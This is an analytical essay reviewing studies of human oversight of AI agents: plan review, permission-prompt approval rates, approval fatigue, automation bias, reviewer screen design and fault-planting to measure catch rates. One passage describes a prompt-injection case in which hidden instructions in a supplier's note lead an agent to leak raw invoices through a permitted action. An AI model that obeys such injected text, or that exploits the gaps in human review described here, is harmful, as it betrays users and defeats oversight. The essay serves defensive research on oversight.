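He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people work through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. One group could edit the agent's plan before it ran, another could check and correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The researchers rated three of the original plans as sound and three as faulty. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the right result:

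| Task | Neither | Checked actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (faulty plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair (faulty plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight (sound plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
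| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the second trade never happened. A tutorial had explained this rule and a button would split the step, but most people who could edit the plan still didn't end up with both trades. People also damaged correct plans, most clearly in the alarm task.

In the task involving a trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action could correct this, and more of them got the right result than people who didn't, though over three-quarters of them still failed. Across all six tasks, the four groups' averages didn't differ significantly.

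Participants' trust hardly depended on the plan's quality. In the two groups that couldn't edit, 81% to 97% of people trusted each sound plan, and 79% to 97% trusted each faulty one. Some of the trust in faulty plans was reasonable, since the "faulty" credit card plan usually worked. The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the systems involved, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but I wouldn't expect either fact to make a well-written bad plan look worse.

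### Harm that depends on earlier steps

While He and colleagues weren't specifically testing interaction effects, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did test them in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

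Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Two-thirds of the harmful ones were harmful only in combination with earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
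| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

On the last screen, the reviewer would see that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. She would have to decide whether that was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and hadn't registered it in advance. When the harm occurred through several intermediate steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens, so the summary didn't visibly help in the cases that most resemble a long plan.

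The better screens also made people reject more harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful and reviewers perform as they did with the best screen. Out of 1,000 requests, they would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and about 140 harmless ones, which is more false alarms than most teams would tolerate for long.

### Why the approval rate doesn't give the miss rate

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these requests may be harmless, so the figure alone can't show that nobody reads the prompts, though people often quote such figures as proof.

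Out of 1,000 requests, an approval rate of 97% means 30 rejections. If ten requests were harmful, the 30 rejections could include all ten or none of them, so the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Only if more than 30 requests were harmful would the approval rate prove that users had missed some. With a share h of harmful requests, the lowest possible miss rate is

1 − 0.03 / h

whenever h is above 3%. Nobody knows h for ordinary use.

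Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands, which seems likely. But users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design or have changed their minds, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its agents. According to the summary in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. This could reflect well-founded trust, or users could be tired of clicking.

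### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering too many requests. Measuring it requires knowing which requests are harmful, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and included a known harmful request in each session. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, without running anything dangerous.

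Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue with a language-model agent, but it has some weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the decline may reflect which testers were still clicking rather than how tired they were. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

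*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, with a much higher catch rate. Participants who judged actions as they came up stopped 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task, approving 96 of 238. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which is closer to ordinary work. Having participants write their own permission rules beforehand didn't help. In the initial sample, those who did so blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 10 to 40), though that group had only 16 people.

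Fatigue also shows up in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

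### Automation bias

A reviewer who isn't tired can still miss an error because of automation bias. Measuring that bias requires a different kind of experiment, which compares people who have an automated aid with people who don't.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an experiment in 1999 with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Half of the students had an aid that announced events they needed to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, although their instruments showed it. Students without the aid missed about 3% of events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it anyway.

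None of the agent experiments above repeats this comparison, because every participant worked with an agent. High trust in faulty plans is consistent with automation bias, but people who had never seen the agent's plan might have made the same mistakes.

One version of the bias seems particular to agents. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants said they had overlooked an agent's first mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. This expectation is understandable, since agents often do correct themselves, but it leads reviewers to pass over the error when it would be easiest to fix.

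### Do people judge interactions better than models?

I know of little evidence that operators are better than models at following how one step changes the next. If they were, their review would be valuable even without special knowledge.

In their work on PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to solve one block puzzle each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. People did far better than the language models of 2023, but the newest models solve much larger puzzles. These people were tested on writing plans, and they may find it easier or harder to spot a flaw in someone else's plan.

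In a more lifelike study of side effects, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave 12 people control of Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa simulated on a computer. Most of them improved the food supply and medical care, which worked well at first. Then the population grew faster than the food supply, and there was famine. Each measure was sensible on its own, but the participants had trouble foreseeing the measures' combined effects over time. Dörner judged their decisions by what happened to the region, which is a fairer test than expert opinion. However, his participants were running an unfamiliar place, so the result is weak evidence about how an operator who has looked after the same system for ten years would do.

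In 2025, the US Air Force directly compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Both proposed *courses of action*, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target.

Speed was the clearest result of the second experiment, held in July, although officials gave inconsistent figures. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. That would make the software about 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said it was 16 times as fast in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He described the software's error rate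 as "commensurate with human error".

The general added that not all the options were viable. As an example of what could go wrong, he mentioned software matching an infrared weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. The weapon suits the target, but the cloud makes the plan useless.

In the third experiment, in September, 97% of the best software's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those that people wrote in about 19 minutes, according to Henley's official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The percentages are hard to interpret because Henley doesn't identify who judged the plans, what standard they used, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how many plans there were.

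The comparison was also uneven, and it set the best of several tools against typical human performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress, with unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of new material to remember. The company behind the best tool had reworked all of this material into a form its software could use. The simulation only partly included weather, the source of the general's example, because staff had to add its effects by hand. So we can infer little from the 97% about whether the software had learned to check for cloud.

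DASH suggests that people are poor at combining many facts when they work from a long written briefing under time pressure. A reviewer with ten minutes to check an agent's 40-step plan is in much the same position.

In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check judged the same 1,053 commands as the testers and blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to catch.

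However, the danger was visible in the text of these commands, and a classifier should do well on such cases. The testers had no private knowledge of the system to help them. An operator who knows that the accountant's spreadsheet still reads from the old server can add information that neither group in this experiment had. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

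### What to put in front of a reviewer

A list of commands makes the reviewer work out the state after each step in her head. It would be better to write it down for her, together with which steps she can't undo, what each step assumes and when the agent must stop. For the database move, the page might look like this:

| Step | Expected state afterward | Can it be undone? | Assumption | Stop if |
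|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the data | A copy exists on separate storage | Yes | "Separate" doesn't mean another folder on the old volume | A test restore fails |
| 2. Stop new writes | Customers can browse but not order | Yes | The agent knows every program that writes to the database | Any record still changes |
| 3. Copy the data | Both servers hold the same records | Yes | The new server has enough space | The records don't match |
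| 4. Switch traffic | New orders go to the new server | Yes, but it gets harder with every order | All programs follow the switch | A program still writes to the old server |
| 5. Delete the old volume | Only the new server and the backup hold the records | **No** | Nothing else uses the old volume | The latest backup can't be restored |

The evidence for these columns is uneven, and it is strongest for stated assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI plans for writing tasks. They planted a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to work out what the AI had assumed at a particular step. A second group had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed,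 a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" question did not improve the result. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so asking reviewers which design they prefer may lead a team to the wrong choice. The study also used writing tasks, which are very different from server maintenance. And participants had to identify the assumptions themselves, so a printed column of assumptions that reviewers can skim may reduce overreliance less.

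The closest evidence on the expected state comes from Hossain and colleagues, who displayed the combined consequence, though the benefit was uncertain. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants checked finished agent runs shown either as a chat or as a workflow diagram. The diagram helped more clearly with errors visible in its structure than with a content error, a fictional place name in a CV. A diagram of a plan may likewise reveal a missing step better than a wrong detail within a step.

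Marking irreversible steps is a common recommendation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes showing in each prompt whether the user could recover from the action, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such flags among the forms of oversight that go beyond a yes or no. Neither tests whether these flags or stop conditions improve catch rates. Stop conditions are still worth writing down in advance, because the reviewer then doesn't have to decide in the middle of a run whether the agent is about to correct itself.

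Who fills in the page also matters, because a planner will copy its own mistakes into the "expected state" column. Hossain and colleagues used a separate program to record what the agent had actually done. In their tests it detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer who relied on its summaries would have had no warning of the rest.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted faults

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful plans by planting some among the real ones, an idea borrowed from fault injection. A planted plan must not run even if a reviewer approves it, and the team should tell reviewers that it sometimes plants plans, but not when.

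Suppose an engineer reviews 400 real plans over three months, and her team adds 40 harmful ones. Half of the harmful plans contain a single step that is plainly wrong. In the other half, every step looks fine but the combination causes harm, such as when one step saves a backup to a volume that a later step deletes.

| Planted fault | Plans | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
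| One step plainly wrong | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Harmful only in combination | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |

She is good at reading commands but poor at following the state from one to the next, which her overall catch rate of 60% doesn't show. A page like the one above might therefore help her more than extra time would.

The team can also use the result to estimate how many harmful plans she missed among the real ones. Suppose she rejected 43 real plans, and investigation found that three had steps that were harmful in combination and the other 40 were fine. If she catches 30% of such harmful plans, there were probably about 3 / 0.3 = 10, and she missed seven. Given the interval for her catch rate, the number she missed could easily be from 3 to 18, and the small count of three adds more uncertainty. The 40 needless rejections, about one good plan in ten, belong in the record too,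 because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

A catch rate of 30% is still far above the rate at which her review of the database move becomes worthwhile. The team would need to plant about 80 faults of that kind to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points either way.

The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. Faults invented quickly are probably easier to spot, so it is better to adapt them from the team's own accidents and near misses. How often faults appear also matters. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and reviewers caught 45% of them even with the plainest screen. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command per session and caught 14% of them. The experiments differ in other ways, but people who keep finding faults have a reason to keep looking. Planting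 one fault in every 11 plans, as this team does, may therefore make the engineer more careful. That helps while the planting continues, but if it does, her measured catch rate won't hold after the planting stops.
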